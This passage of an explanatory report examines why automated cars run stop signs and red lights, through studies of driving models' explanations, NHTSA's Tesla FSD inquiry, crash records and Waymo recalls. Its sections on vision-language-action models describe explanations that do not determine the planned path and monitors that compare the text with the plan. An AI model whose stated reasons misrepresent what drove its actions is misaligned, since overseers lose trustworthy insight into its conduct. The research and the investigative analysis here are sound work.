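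Alpamayo-1.5's planned driving changed with the meaning of the inserted explanation. An explanation that mentioned a nonexistent car ahead shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, while one that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the imaginary car, the simulated vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been after 5.9 seconds. Reinserting the model's own words changed nothing in the step-by-step tests, so the insertion process itself did not cause these changes. The Alpamayo models learned from real footage and may rely more on text when the images come from a simulator, so the researchers treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

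Manalu and colleagues used real footage and measured each effect against the effect of blanking the cameras. They also subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

| Model | Agreement between words and path | Effect of replacing the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | 74–91% at stop signs | Depends on the presence of text much more than on its meaning |
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 left/right statements | Deleting the text matters more than changing its meaning |
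| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 left/right statements | One kind of rewrite had 15% of the camera-blanking effect, two others about 3% or less |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 left/right statements | Changes of meaning had 14–19% of the camera-blanking effect |

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed its planned path hardly more than paraphrasing the explanation did. A false explanation can change the path, but the model can evidently plan much the same path with no explanation, so it is hard to call the original explanation the cause of the original path.

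*CausalDriveBench* (2026) goes further and reports that the text has no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5. It inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and found nearly identical paths as long as the model had either images or past motion. The conflict may partly be about what counts as a small shift, since the largest average shift that Manalu and colleagues found was 0.64 metres, which another team could call nearly identical. But that doesn't explain finding no influence at all. The most defensible reading is that the text has a real but modest effect on Alpamayo-1.5, and that the cameras matter much more.

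In the Uber tests, the effect was three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version of R1 was trained without reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with it, so the agreement reward may have strengthened the link. Alpamayo-1.5 also had more training data and a stronger language model, either of which could have contributed. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes another approach, which rewards faithfulness directly, with a trained critic that scores it alongside the accuracy of the path.

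### What an explanation is good evidence for

Stated reasons seem more reliable about what a network detected than about why it acted. In 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that the model had cited. The new explanations no longer treated the object as present, but the new paths didn't always match those explanations.

A red-light test in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) shows how a model's stated reasons can mislead an investigator. While the car was waiting at a red light, the researchers altered the text that described its recent motion. The model still wrote that it should stay stopped because of the red light and the pedestrians, but its planned path no longer kept it there. This suggests the ego-status shortcut, in which the path follows the car's recorded motion. Someone who had only the explanation and the path would probably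 diagnose a bad objective instead, because the model had named the light correctly and planned to go anyway.

The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns more generally that such text may explain an action after the fact without having determined it. An engineer investigating a rolling stop should therefore treat the explanation "stopping for the stop sign" much like a sign drawn on the screen. Both are good evidence that some part of the network detected the sign, but the engineer still has to remove the sign from the images to find out whether it affected the speed.

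A change in the explanation may be a useful warning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's input in eight ways, producing 15,968 test cases. The path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. This doesn't show that the explanation caused the path to move, because a disturbance severe enough to alter one output is likely to alter the other.

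A monitor in a moving car also has no undisturbed version to compare with. It would have to check the explanation against the planned path, which *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes as difficult because explanations often refer to things in the scene, while the path is only a series of coordinates. For a stop sign, the check could be fairly simple. If the text describes a stop but the planned speed never reaches zero, something is wrong, though the mismatch alone doesn't show what.

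## What can the records of a real violation prove?

An investigator of a violation on a public road has only what the car, the driver and any nearby cameras recorded, and cannot repeat the event with the sign uncovered. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to hand over the records it holds, as it has for FSD in PE25012, its inquiry into traffic violations.

### Cars that stopped at a red light and then went

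NHTSA opened the case on 7 October 2025 with 58 incidents, 44 from complaints and the rest from crash reports and the media. Fourteen of the 58 were crashes, and the incidents together involved 23 injuries and no deaths, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

Behavior at red lights was one of the two most common problems, with 18 complaints and one media report. Tesla had reported six more cases in which the car drove into a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of these cars had apparently stopped completely first.

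In these cases, a car that had missed the light entirely would have had no reason to stop, unless it was waiting behind another vehicle. Something must have changed while the car waited. The software may have matched a green arrow for the next lane to the car's own lane, as probably happened in Musk's version 12 drive. Or the policy may treat a red light like a stop sign and go once the junction is clear, which would be a bad objective.

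A complaint about a Model Y in November 2025, copied on vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11703475* (2025), describes a similar sequence. The car stopped at a red light about 100 feet before a road, then sped through it and a second red light at the road, and turned right. Many US junctions allow a right turn on red after a full stop. The software may have treated the two lights as one junction and the first stop as sufficient, which would be a perception failure. But the owner doesn't mention FSD, so the driver may have pressed the accelerator.

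By 3 December NHTSA had 80 reports, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, a news report on a Canadian information-rights group's site, compares the 62 complaints with the earlier 58 incidents. The like-for-like increase is from 58 to 80, or 38% in eight weeks. This doesn't show that FSD got worse, because news of the investigation probably prompted some owners to complain, and the count isn't adjusted for miles driven.

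The investigation may also reveal little about rolling stops. NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect lists red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings, but not stop signs. The investigation could still cover them, since the list isn't exhaustive and the system under investigation includes Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control.

### Why did it keep happening in Joppa?

Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA established this with help from the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police, and concluded that the problem may be repeatable.

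Coincidence is a poor explanation. Suppose the United States has 300,000 junctions with traffic lights, each equally likely to produce a report. Among 25 red-light reports, the expected number of pairs from the same junction is

(25 × 24 ÷ 2) ÷ 300,000 = 0.001

Teslas don't use all junctions equally, but even if only 3,000 junctions could produce a report, the expected number would be just 0.1. So something about the Joppa junction probably matters, and there are several candidates:

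- The lights may be hard to read or to match to lanes, or the sun may shine behind them at certain hours. This would be a perception failure.
- The stored map may assign the lights to the wrong lanes, so every car that uses the map repeats the error.
- The junction may have long red phases and a clear view of an empty crossing road. A policy that treats red lights like stop signs would run the light there more often than elsewhere.
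- Local police may have looked for more cases after the first, while similar junctions elsewhere went unnoticed.

The timing of the incidents would help identify the cause. If they all happened in the hour before sunset, that would suggest glare, and if the cars always set off as a neighbouring arrow turned green, the software was probably reading the wrong light. NHTSA's opening document gives no such details.

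NHTSA says it understands that Tesla has acted to address the issue at this junction. A maker can change a map entry for one place more easily than it can retrain a network for it, so a local fix would be slight evidence that the fault lay in the map or the assignment of lights to lanes. But Tesla could also have added a local instruction to wait, which would hide a bad objective and a misread light equally well.

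### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 3 December NHTSA sent Tesla eleven requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The fifth is the most useful for finding the cause. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and runs to the end of the incident. It has to cover:

- how the system perceived and classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, and whether this conflicted with the map
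- the movement and lane that the system planned
- what the system indicated to the driver, including its planned response and any warnings
- the driver's steering, braking and acceleration, with the system's readings of attention and hands on the wheel
- what the car did, including when it stopped, set off or used its turn signals, and any faults

NHTSA has therefore asked separately for what the system perceived and what it planned. Suppose two cars each wait at a red light and then drive through it.

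| Seconds before crossing the line | Car D | Car E |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Perceived signal red, plan to wait | Perceived signal red, plan to wait |
| 2.5 | Arrow for the next lane turns green | Last crossing car clears the junction |
| 2.0 | Perceived signal changes to green | Perceived signal still red |
| 1.5 | Plan changes to go | Plan changes to go |

Car D had a perception failure and car E had a bad objective, though a video from the pavement would show both cars doing the same thing. The order of events also matters, because if D's plan had changed before its perceived signal did, the misreading couldn't explain the decision. At FSD's rate of about 36 cycles a second, the two changes could be less than 0.03 seconds apart. NHTSA asks for timestamps but doesn't specify their precision, and whole seconds would often be too coarse.

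The 30-second limit may cut off some useful evidence. It is long enough to cover the approach of a car travelling at 45 mph, which covers about 600 metres in that time. But if a car waits at a red light for a minute before driving through, the timeline starts halfway through the wait and omits how the car responded to the light on the approach.

The request also covers only confirmed or alleged crashes, which made up 14 of the original 58 incidents. Tesla must still produce any logs, videos and centre-display recordings it has for the other incidents under the fourth request, but NHTSA would have to reconstruct the sequence of events itself.

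### Perceived and planned

The next table combines what the software perceived with what it planned for a car that drove through a red light or stop sign. "Right" means the software had identified the sign or signal and assigned it to the correct lane in time to stop.

| Perceived state | Planned response | Driver's accelerator | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Go | Not pressed | Bad objective |
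| Wrong | Go | Not pressed | Perception failure |
| Right | Stop | Not pressed | Faulty control |
| Wrong | Stop | Not pressed | Faulty control, because the misreading didn't change the plan |
| Right or wrong | Stop | Pressed | Driver override |
| Right or wrong | Go | Pressed | As in the first two rows, but the driver may also have caused the violation |

The second row doesn't rule out a bad objective. A car that missed a stop sign might have rolled through it even with a correct reading, and the record of a single pass can't show whether it would have. The first row is stronger evidence, but only if the planner used the logged reading, which may be just a side output.

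A car can misread a light and still plan to stop, for example because it has detected a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle ahead. If it then fails to stop, the investigator should look at the brakes, the road surface and the commands the software sent. Such cases are probably rare.

Someone also has to decide whether the perceived state was right. NHTSA asks Tesla to do this, though Tesla has a stake in the answer. Video from the car may settle the question, as may the traffic light's timing records or another driver's dashcam footage, if anyone saved them.

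Driver override is often the easiest cause to confirm, because the accelerator position is an ordinary measurement. In Texas, a Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. As in Key Largo, the override doesn't show what the software had detected.

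### What has Tesla answered?

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA granted a series of extensions. The January extension moved most of the deadlines to 23 February, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla said its keyword search for possible violations had left 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. If 1% of them described a relevant incident, that would add 83 cases to the 80 reports NHTSA already had, though some could be duplicates. Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week for the detailed requests. It was also answering two other NHTSA inquiries.

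In February, NHTSA moved the deadline for the incident data and files to 9 March because Tesla had to convert them into a readable format. In early March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes, and agreed to limit those answers to FSD (Supervised). The investigation also covers the earlier FSD (Beta), the name under which Tesla released and then removed the rolling-stop function, but Tesla doesn't have to explain those two changes in these answers.

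On 20 March, NHTSA granted the last known extension, which set four dates for the timelines. Tesla would send the agreed data by 27 March where it was available, and a detailed written account by 3 April where it was not. Supporting data would follow by 10 April, and further explanations by 17 April if necessary. The cases with only a written account will be much harder to diagnose, because NHTSA can't check Tesla's description against the car's measurements.

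None of Tesla's answers seems to be public. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, but they must normally also supply a redacted version for the public. In the low-visibility investigation, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says one Tesla response has no public version because the confidentiality request covered it "in its entirety". Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents then in that file were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

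There is also no public sign that NHTSA has closed PE25012 or upgraded it to an engineering analysis. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the investigation but reported no outcome. NHTSA may already have enough evidence to identify the causes, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

### What each record contains

For someone outside NHTSA and Tesla, the main public record is the crash report. A 2021 standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was engaged within the 30 seconds before impact. The report can list the car, the place, the speed before the crash, the injuries and whether the manufacturer has confirmed that the system was engaged, and it has space for a narrative.

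Tesla redacts nearly all of its crash narratives, along with the software version, so the public can't separate Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes. It has argued that disclosure would harm it financially. Electrek found in July 2026 that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none of their narratives.

A crash narrative can change the diagnosis. In one crash, a Tesla robotaxi drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. According to Electrek's account of the narratives Tesla later released, a remote operator was driving. Anyone who had only the speed and the damage would probably have blamed the software.

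An event data recorder (EDR) saves a short record when a collision triggers it. US rules mainly cover speed, accelerator and brake use in the five seconds before the crash, plus data such as seat belt use and airbag deployment. A car going 45 mph covers about 100 metres in five seconds, so the record can show whether it slowed for a stop sign. But the rules don't require the recorder to save what the software perceived, and a car that runs a red light without hitting anything usually leaves no EDR record.

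Tesla's logs could fill this gap. The files it agreed to convert for NHTSA include CAN data, EDR data, video and a type that the February memo abbreviates as PAR without explanation. CAN is the network over which a car's electronic units exchange messages, such as pedal positions and wheel speeds. The memo doesn't describe the files' contents, so it is unclear whether they include the perceived signal and the plan. If they don't, Tesla might have to rerun the video through the same software version and check the result against how the car drove.

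| Record | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's complaint | What the driver noticed | Whether FSD was engaged, and what it perceived |
| Crash report | Place, car, injuries, confirmed engagement | Perceived state and plan |
| Event data recorder | Speed and pedal use just before a crash | Signs, signals and plan |
| Video | The real sign or light, and the traffic | What the network extracted from the images |
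| Maker's logs | Possibly perception, plan, alerts and driver input | Whether the plan depended on the logged perception |

Severe crashes can destroy the most useful data. Two US senators noted in a June 2026 letter that Tesla's automated system receives nothing if a crash disables the car's communications (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Investigators may still be able to recover data from the wreck.

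Late reports are another problem because a shop or a passing driver may have already deleted video that showed the colour of the light. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), the agency opened an audit in August 2025 after finding that Tesla had submitted some crash reports several months or more after the crashes. The order then in force required most such reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice.

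Crash reports also misrepresent how common each cause is. Suppose cars with a bad objective run 1,000 stop signs in total, cars that miss signs run another 1,000, and another vehicle is crossing on 10% of the approaches. The cars that miss signs meet crossing traffic 100 times. If their drivers intervene in 90 of those cases, the other ten end in crashes. The cars with a bad objective stop when they detect crossing traffic, so they run signs only at empty junctions and may not crash at all. All ten crash reports would then involve perception failures, although the two causes produced equal numbers of violations.

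The standing order doesn't cover violations without a crash, and the senators want NHTSA to add them. They also criticise Tesla for counting a crash as an FSD crash in its safety statistics only if the system was active within five seconds of impact. If a driver takes control eight seconds before impact, the crash falls within NHTSA's 30-second window but not Tesla's.

### The crash in Buena Vista

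At about 6:57 p.m. on 6 July 2025, New Jersey police went to a crash at County Route 671 and Chestnut Avenue in Buena Vista Township. A 2019 Tesla Model 3 had failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The crash killed the Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, and injured the Tesla's driver and three passengers.

Local reports of the crash didn't mention driver assistance. More than a year later, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) matched it to one of Tesla's redacted federal reports. Tesla had marked the engagement status as "Verified Engaged" and reported that it had EDR data and telematics, the data that a car sends to its maker. The match is part of Electrek's series *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, which pairs such reports with crashes that the news covered as ordinary accidents.

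Lambert writes that the public had taken this for an ordinary human-error crash and that it wasn't one. The first part is fair, but confirmed engagement doesn't establish the second. At least four explanations remain:

1. The software missed the stop sign or decided that it didn't apply to the car's lane.
2. The software read the sign correctly and planned to go through.
3. The car was using Autopilot without Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, so stopping at the sign was entirely the driver's job.
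4. The driver pressed the accelerator and overrode the system, as in Key Largo and Texas.

The reporting window also leaves room for the driver to have taken over shortly before the impact.

The Tesla was probably going much faster than 5 mph, because a crash at that speed would have been unlikely to kill someone in another car and injure all four people in the Tesla. A higher speed fits a missed sign, an override or a system with no stop-sign function better than an ordinary rolling stop copied from human drivers. A bad objective is still possible, because some people drive through stop signs without slowing and a network could have learned from them.

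Tesla redacted three parts of the report. In a report on a different fatal crash, Electrek found that Tesla had hidden the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. If Tesla hid the same three here, publishing the software version could help show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot. The EDR should show whether the driver pressed the accelerator. But an investigator would still need to know what sign the car perceived and what speed it planned to choose between the first two explanations.

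On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends. In Buena Vista, by contrast, Tesla's data confirm that FSD was engaged, but no public account explains what the driver was doing.

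### How much warning does a driver need?

A supervising driver has to notice the mistake and correct it in time, whatever caused it. Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 45 mph. To stop gently, at 2 m/s², it has to start braking 101 metres before the line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 4 m/s², needs 81 metres. The difference is 20 metres, so the driver has about one second to notice that the car hasn't started to slow down.

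An alert one second before the line would be useless at this speed, because the car would cross before the driver's foot reached the brake. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla how long before each violation the first alert came and how fast the car was going then.

When a car has stopped and then sets off on red, the driver has a better chance of preventing a crash than of preventing the violation. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops it about 3.4 metres past the line, and one who reacts in 2.5 seconds stops it about 9.4 metres past. If crossing traffic is 8 metres beyond the line, only the driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops before reaching it.

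The cause of a violation affects which warnings are possible. If the software correctly identifies a red light but plans to go, a simple check could detect the conflict and sound an alert before the car moves. If it misreads the light as green, the check would find no conflict because the plan agrees with the reading. Showing the planned movement on the screen could help in both cases, because the driver can compare it with the real light.

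The absence of a warning is poor evidence of what caused a violation. Software that has misread a light can't warn about running it, and a maker that intends a rolling stop may see no reason to sound an alert. According to FIPA, many drivers told regulators that their cars gave no warning before behaving erratically, while Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

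NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened, including when the system gave no adequate warning. In the 45 mph example, the answer depends on that one second, and it would be the same whether the software missed the light or read it correctly and planned to ignore it.

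## How does the cause change the repair?

Adding pictures of stop signs to the training data can help a car that misses signs, but it won't fix a car that reads the sign and rolls through anyway. Car A from the decision model is an example of the second kind. It stops only when the expected penalty for rolling, pV, exceeds the penalty for stopping, which is 1. Car A reads the sign almost perfectly (p = 0.98), but its V is only 1. If better training images raise p to 0.999, pV is still below 1 and the car still rolls. Even at p = 1, pV would only equal the penalty for stopping, not exceed it. Raising V to 1.1 would make the car stop without any improvement in perception, because pV would be 1.078.

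Car B has barely detected the sign (p = 0.02), but its V is 20, so it would stop if p rose above 0.05. An engineer who mistook this fault for a bad objective could also make the car stop by raising V to 51. The car would then stop for anything it assigned at least a 2% probability of being a stop sign. If 30 in every 1,000 junctions without a sign have a red awning or a shadow that scores between 2% and 5%, B would stop unnecessarily at all 30. It would still drive past a sign slightly dirtier than the one in the test.

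### Matching the repair to the fault

The obvious repairs for a car that misreads signs are better cameras, a way to keep them clean, and more labelled images of the signs it gets wrong. None of these helps when a lorry hides the sign completely, but a map of sign locations can. Suppose the cameras miss 2% of stop signs and the map lacks 1%. If the two kinds of error are independent, only one stop sign in 5,000 will be missed by both. The map will also contain signs that have since been taken down, so the maker has to decide which source to trust when they conflict.

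A visibility check slows the car down without changing how it reads signs. If the car can read a sign in fog only from 25 metres away, it must be travelling at no more than 10 metres per second (22 mph) to stop gently, at 2 m/s², before the sign. The maker has to choose how cautious the car should be, so this repair for a perception failure also changes the objective.

The quickest way to repair a bad objective is to remove a setting, as Tesla did when it disabled the rolling-stop function in 2022. If the network learned to roll through stops from human drivers, the maker has to give full stops more weight in the demonstrations or reward them more.

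A network that never learned to read a sign because its demonstrators ignored the sign needs both kinds of repair. Labelled images can teach it to represent the sign, but the old demonstrations still won't teach it to slow down there.

| Repair | Car that misses the sign | Car that reads it and rolls |
|---|---|---|
| More labelled images of hard-to-read signs | Misses fewer signs | Still rolls |
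| Stored sign locations | Stops at signs the cameras miss, and at some that are gone | Still rolls |
| Slowing in poor visibility | Has more time to read the sign | Approaches more slowly, still rolls |
| More full stops in the training data, or a larger reward for them | Still misses the sign, may stop at junctions without one | Stops |
| Removing a driver setting | No change | Stops, if the setting caused the roll |
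| Restricting where or when the car drives | Fewer violations | Fewer violations |

A maker can use the last repair while still looking for the cause. Waymo has done this twice in 2026. It reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its driverless cars might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. The cars may still have misjudged the water's depth. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure.

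In the second case, cars entered freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so the cause could be a bad objective, a perception failure or both. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving and planned an update to make the cars detect the zones and avoid entering them. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

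### A rule check that overrides the policy

A maker can also leave the learned policy alone and add a separate program that checks each plan before the car carries it out. Waymo's onboard layer for checking proposed paths is an example. At a stop sign, a simple check could work like this:

1. The policy proposes a path with a speed at each point.
2. The check takes from perception, a stored map or both whether a stop sign applies to the car's lane and where the stop line is.
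3. It tests whether the planned speed reaches zero just before the line.
4. If so, the plan goes to the controls unchanged. If not, the check substitutes a speed that stops the car at the line, or selects another of the policy's proposed paths that does.
5. Once the wheels have stopped, the check records this and allows the car to proceed when the junction is clear. Without the record, the car would never leave.

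Overriding the policy can make the ride less smooth, especially if the check acts late. Suppose the policy brakes at a gentle 2 m/s² but would cross the line at 5 mph. At d metres from the line, the car's speed in m/s is √(5 + 4d), and the highest speed from which it can stop in time is √(2ad), where a is the maximum braking the check allows. If a is 3 m/s², the check has to take over 2.5 metres before the line, at about 9 mph. If a is 6 m/s², it can take over about 60 centimetres before the line, at about 6 mph, but the passengers will feel a jolt. Taking over earlier is gentler, but it will sometimes override a policy that was about to stop the car anyway.

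The check still depends on perception. Suppose a car runs 100 stop signs, having read 90 correctly and missed ten. A check that uses the same perception would prevent only the 90 violations where the car read the sign. If it also uses a map that contains 95% of all stop signs, it should prevent nine or ten of the others as well. But a strict check also makes the car stop fully at every sign it falsely detects, even where the policy would have sensibly ignored the detection.

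Jain and colleagues' filter for Drive-JEPA depended on perception in the same way. It clearly raised the driving score when it had exact facts about the scene, but when the facts came from a model that missed many red lights, the gain could have been chance. The overall score doesn't show how many violations the filter prevented or how hard the car braked, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about stop signs.

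The check's records can also help a maker find bad objectives without any car running a stop sign. Each override at a stop sign is a case in which the software detected the sign but the policy planned not to stop. If the policy uses the same reading as the check, each override is an example of a bad objective.

### What Tesla changed in February 2023

On 25 January 2023, a year after Tesla decided to remove the rolling-stop function, NHTSA told the company about concerns with FSD Beta in four situations and asked for a recall. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis, but on 7 February it decided to recall all 362,758 cars that had the software or were about to receive it. Fortune (2023) reported that regulators had pressured the company into it. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the company lists the four situations in which the car could break local traffic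 laws or customs:

1. Driving or turning through certain junctions on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for some time.
2. The length of time the car stands still at certain stop signs, particularly when the junction is clear.
3. Adjusting speed where the limit changes, based on the signs it has detected, the driver's speed offset or both.
4. Changing out of certain turn-only lanes to continue straight on.

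Tesla describes the second as "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", which could almost mean that the car waits too long. NHTSA said more plainly in its recall statement that the car may "not come to a complete stop at a stop sign", according to AARP's *Tesla Recalls More Than 360,000 Vehicles Over Potential Crash Risk*.

Tesla entered "NR", for not reported, under "Description of the Cause". It promised an over-the-air update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers" in the four situations. In the form's field for how the repaired software differs from the old, Tesla wrote that the old version does not contain the improvements. These answers don't show whether Tesla changed a rule for stopping, the detection of signs or something else.

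The phrase "particularly when the intersection is clear" is weak evidence of a bad objective. A car whose objective favours rolling should roll mostly at empty junctions, while dirt hides a sign whether or not another car is there. However, NHTSA may have noticed the short stops more easily where the car had no other reason to wait. The third situation combines a possible misreading with a driver setting, and Tesla doesn't separate them.

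The warranty claims are weak evidence. Tesla found 18 that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. The earliest is from May 2019, well over a year before the update that introduced the rolling-stop function, so the claims correspond only loosely to FSD Beta.

Six months after the recall, Musk livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12, which by his account had almost no hand-written code left. The car rolled over a stop line. If Tesla had made the February repair in the code, replacing the code would have removed the repair, and Tesla would have had to train the car to stop again.

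### Waymo's school-bus recall

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed such buses in Austin. Waymo submitted its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on 10 December for the software in 3,067 vehicles. The company left the form's cause field empty, but its description of the defect gives a much fuller account than Tesla's.

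The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, but the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drove on to clear the way. This feature was old, but the problem began with a 20 August release that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

By this account, the cars recognised the bus well enough to yield, so failing to detect it wasn't the cause. A wrong prediction triggered the violation, and a bad objective allowed it by putting getting out of the way above staying stopped. The update reversed that priority for buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo could instead have gone back to the old prediction method, but the next wrong prediction might then have set the car moving again.

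Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November, before it decided on the recall. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five had happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may still have had the old software, because Waymo was updating the fleet in stages.

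That explanation can't account for the later cases. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, or 23, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best documented case, which happened on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

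On video, this pass would look much like the earlier ones, with the car stopping for a bus and then going. But a human assistant's misreading caused this one, and changing the car's priorities couldn't have prevented it. A better repair would be to give the assistant a clearer view, or to require a second opinion before a "No" can let a stopped car go.

There may also have been other causes. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not even stop. In early December he provided seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). It would need such data to improve how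 its cars recognize a bus's signals, so it probably considered perception a possible part of the problem.

The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when school buses were running, a repair that doesn't require knowing the cause. Waymo declined, according to the district's police chief, whom Koopman quotes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

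### What a repair can prove

If a repair affects only one possible cause, its success or failure is evidence about that cause. Suppose an investigator considers a perception failure and a bad objective equally likely. The maker improves the reading of signs, leaves the planner untouched, and the violations mostly stop. If that outcome had a 90% chance with a perception failure and a 10% chance with a bad objective, the probability of a perception failure rises to

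0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose the maker retrains the whole network on new sign images and new demonstrations of full stops. The violations would probably stop whichever fault the car had. If the chances are 90% and 80%, the same result raises the probability of a perception failure to only

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

Retraining can fix the car while teaching its maker almost nothing about what was wrong. In an end-to-end network, changing only the training images wouldn't fully isolate the cause, because retraining can alter how the network uses a sign as well as whether it detects one. Codevilla and colleagues found that even a different random seed produced a noticeably more cautious driver.

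The maker can draw a stronger inference by freezing part of the network, as Seyam and colleagues did when they retrained only the planning part of DiffusionDrive and cut its collisions by about half. It can also retrain several copies, some with only the new sign images, some with only the new demonstrations, and some with the old data as a control. If only the copies with new demonstrations stop fully at clear signs, the maker has good evidence of a bad objective. These tests require more training runs, and a company that just wants the violations to end has little reason to pay for them.

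Waymo's update falls between these extremes. It made a specific change to the priorities, but it also included "other enhancements" to behaviour around stopped school buses. Even if the violations had ended that week, the priority change might not have been the cause.

The early counts were also too small to show much. Before the update, the district reported 1.5 passes a week. Allowing for holidays, there were about five school weeks between 20 November and mid-January, so 7.5 passes would be expected at that rate. The district counted about five. Even if the update had changed nothing, a count of five or fewer would occur about 24% of the time.

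The later record is much stronger evidence. Waymo linked 12 citations to the original behaviour, all within about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. If Waymo's figure of zero for that period is right and police were still issuing citations as before, at least one of Waymo's changes worked. But Waymo had made several by then, so the figure can't confirm the diagnosis from December.

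Continued violations after a repair don't refute the original diagnosis either. A remote assistant's mistake caused the January pass, so the cars could have had the priority fault that Waymo described, and Waymo could have fixed it. To test this, an investigator would have to check whether, in the cases after 17 November where the car left on its own, the software had determined that the car was blocking the bus.

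A local repair is even harder to interpret. At the Joppa junction, either changing a map entry or adding an instruction to wait could end the red-light violations, but for different reasons.

### What must a maker show about cause?

US recall law requires a maker to describe a defect but not to explain its cause. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015) requires recall reports to include a detailed description of the defect and its safety risk, the number of vehicles, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. The agency's form has a field for the cause, but the rules have no separate item for it, so it is unsurprising that Tesla entered "NR" and Waymo left the field empty. The rules do require a remedy, and when Waymo's flood report lacked one, NHTSA cited the rule and asked for a description.

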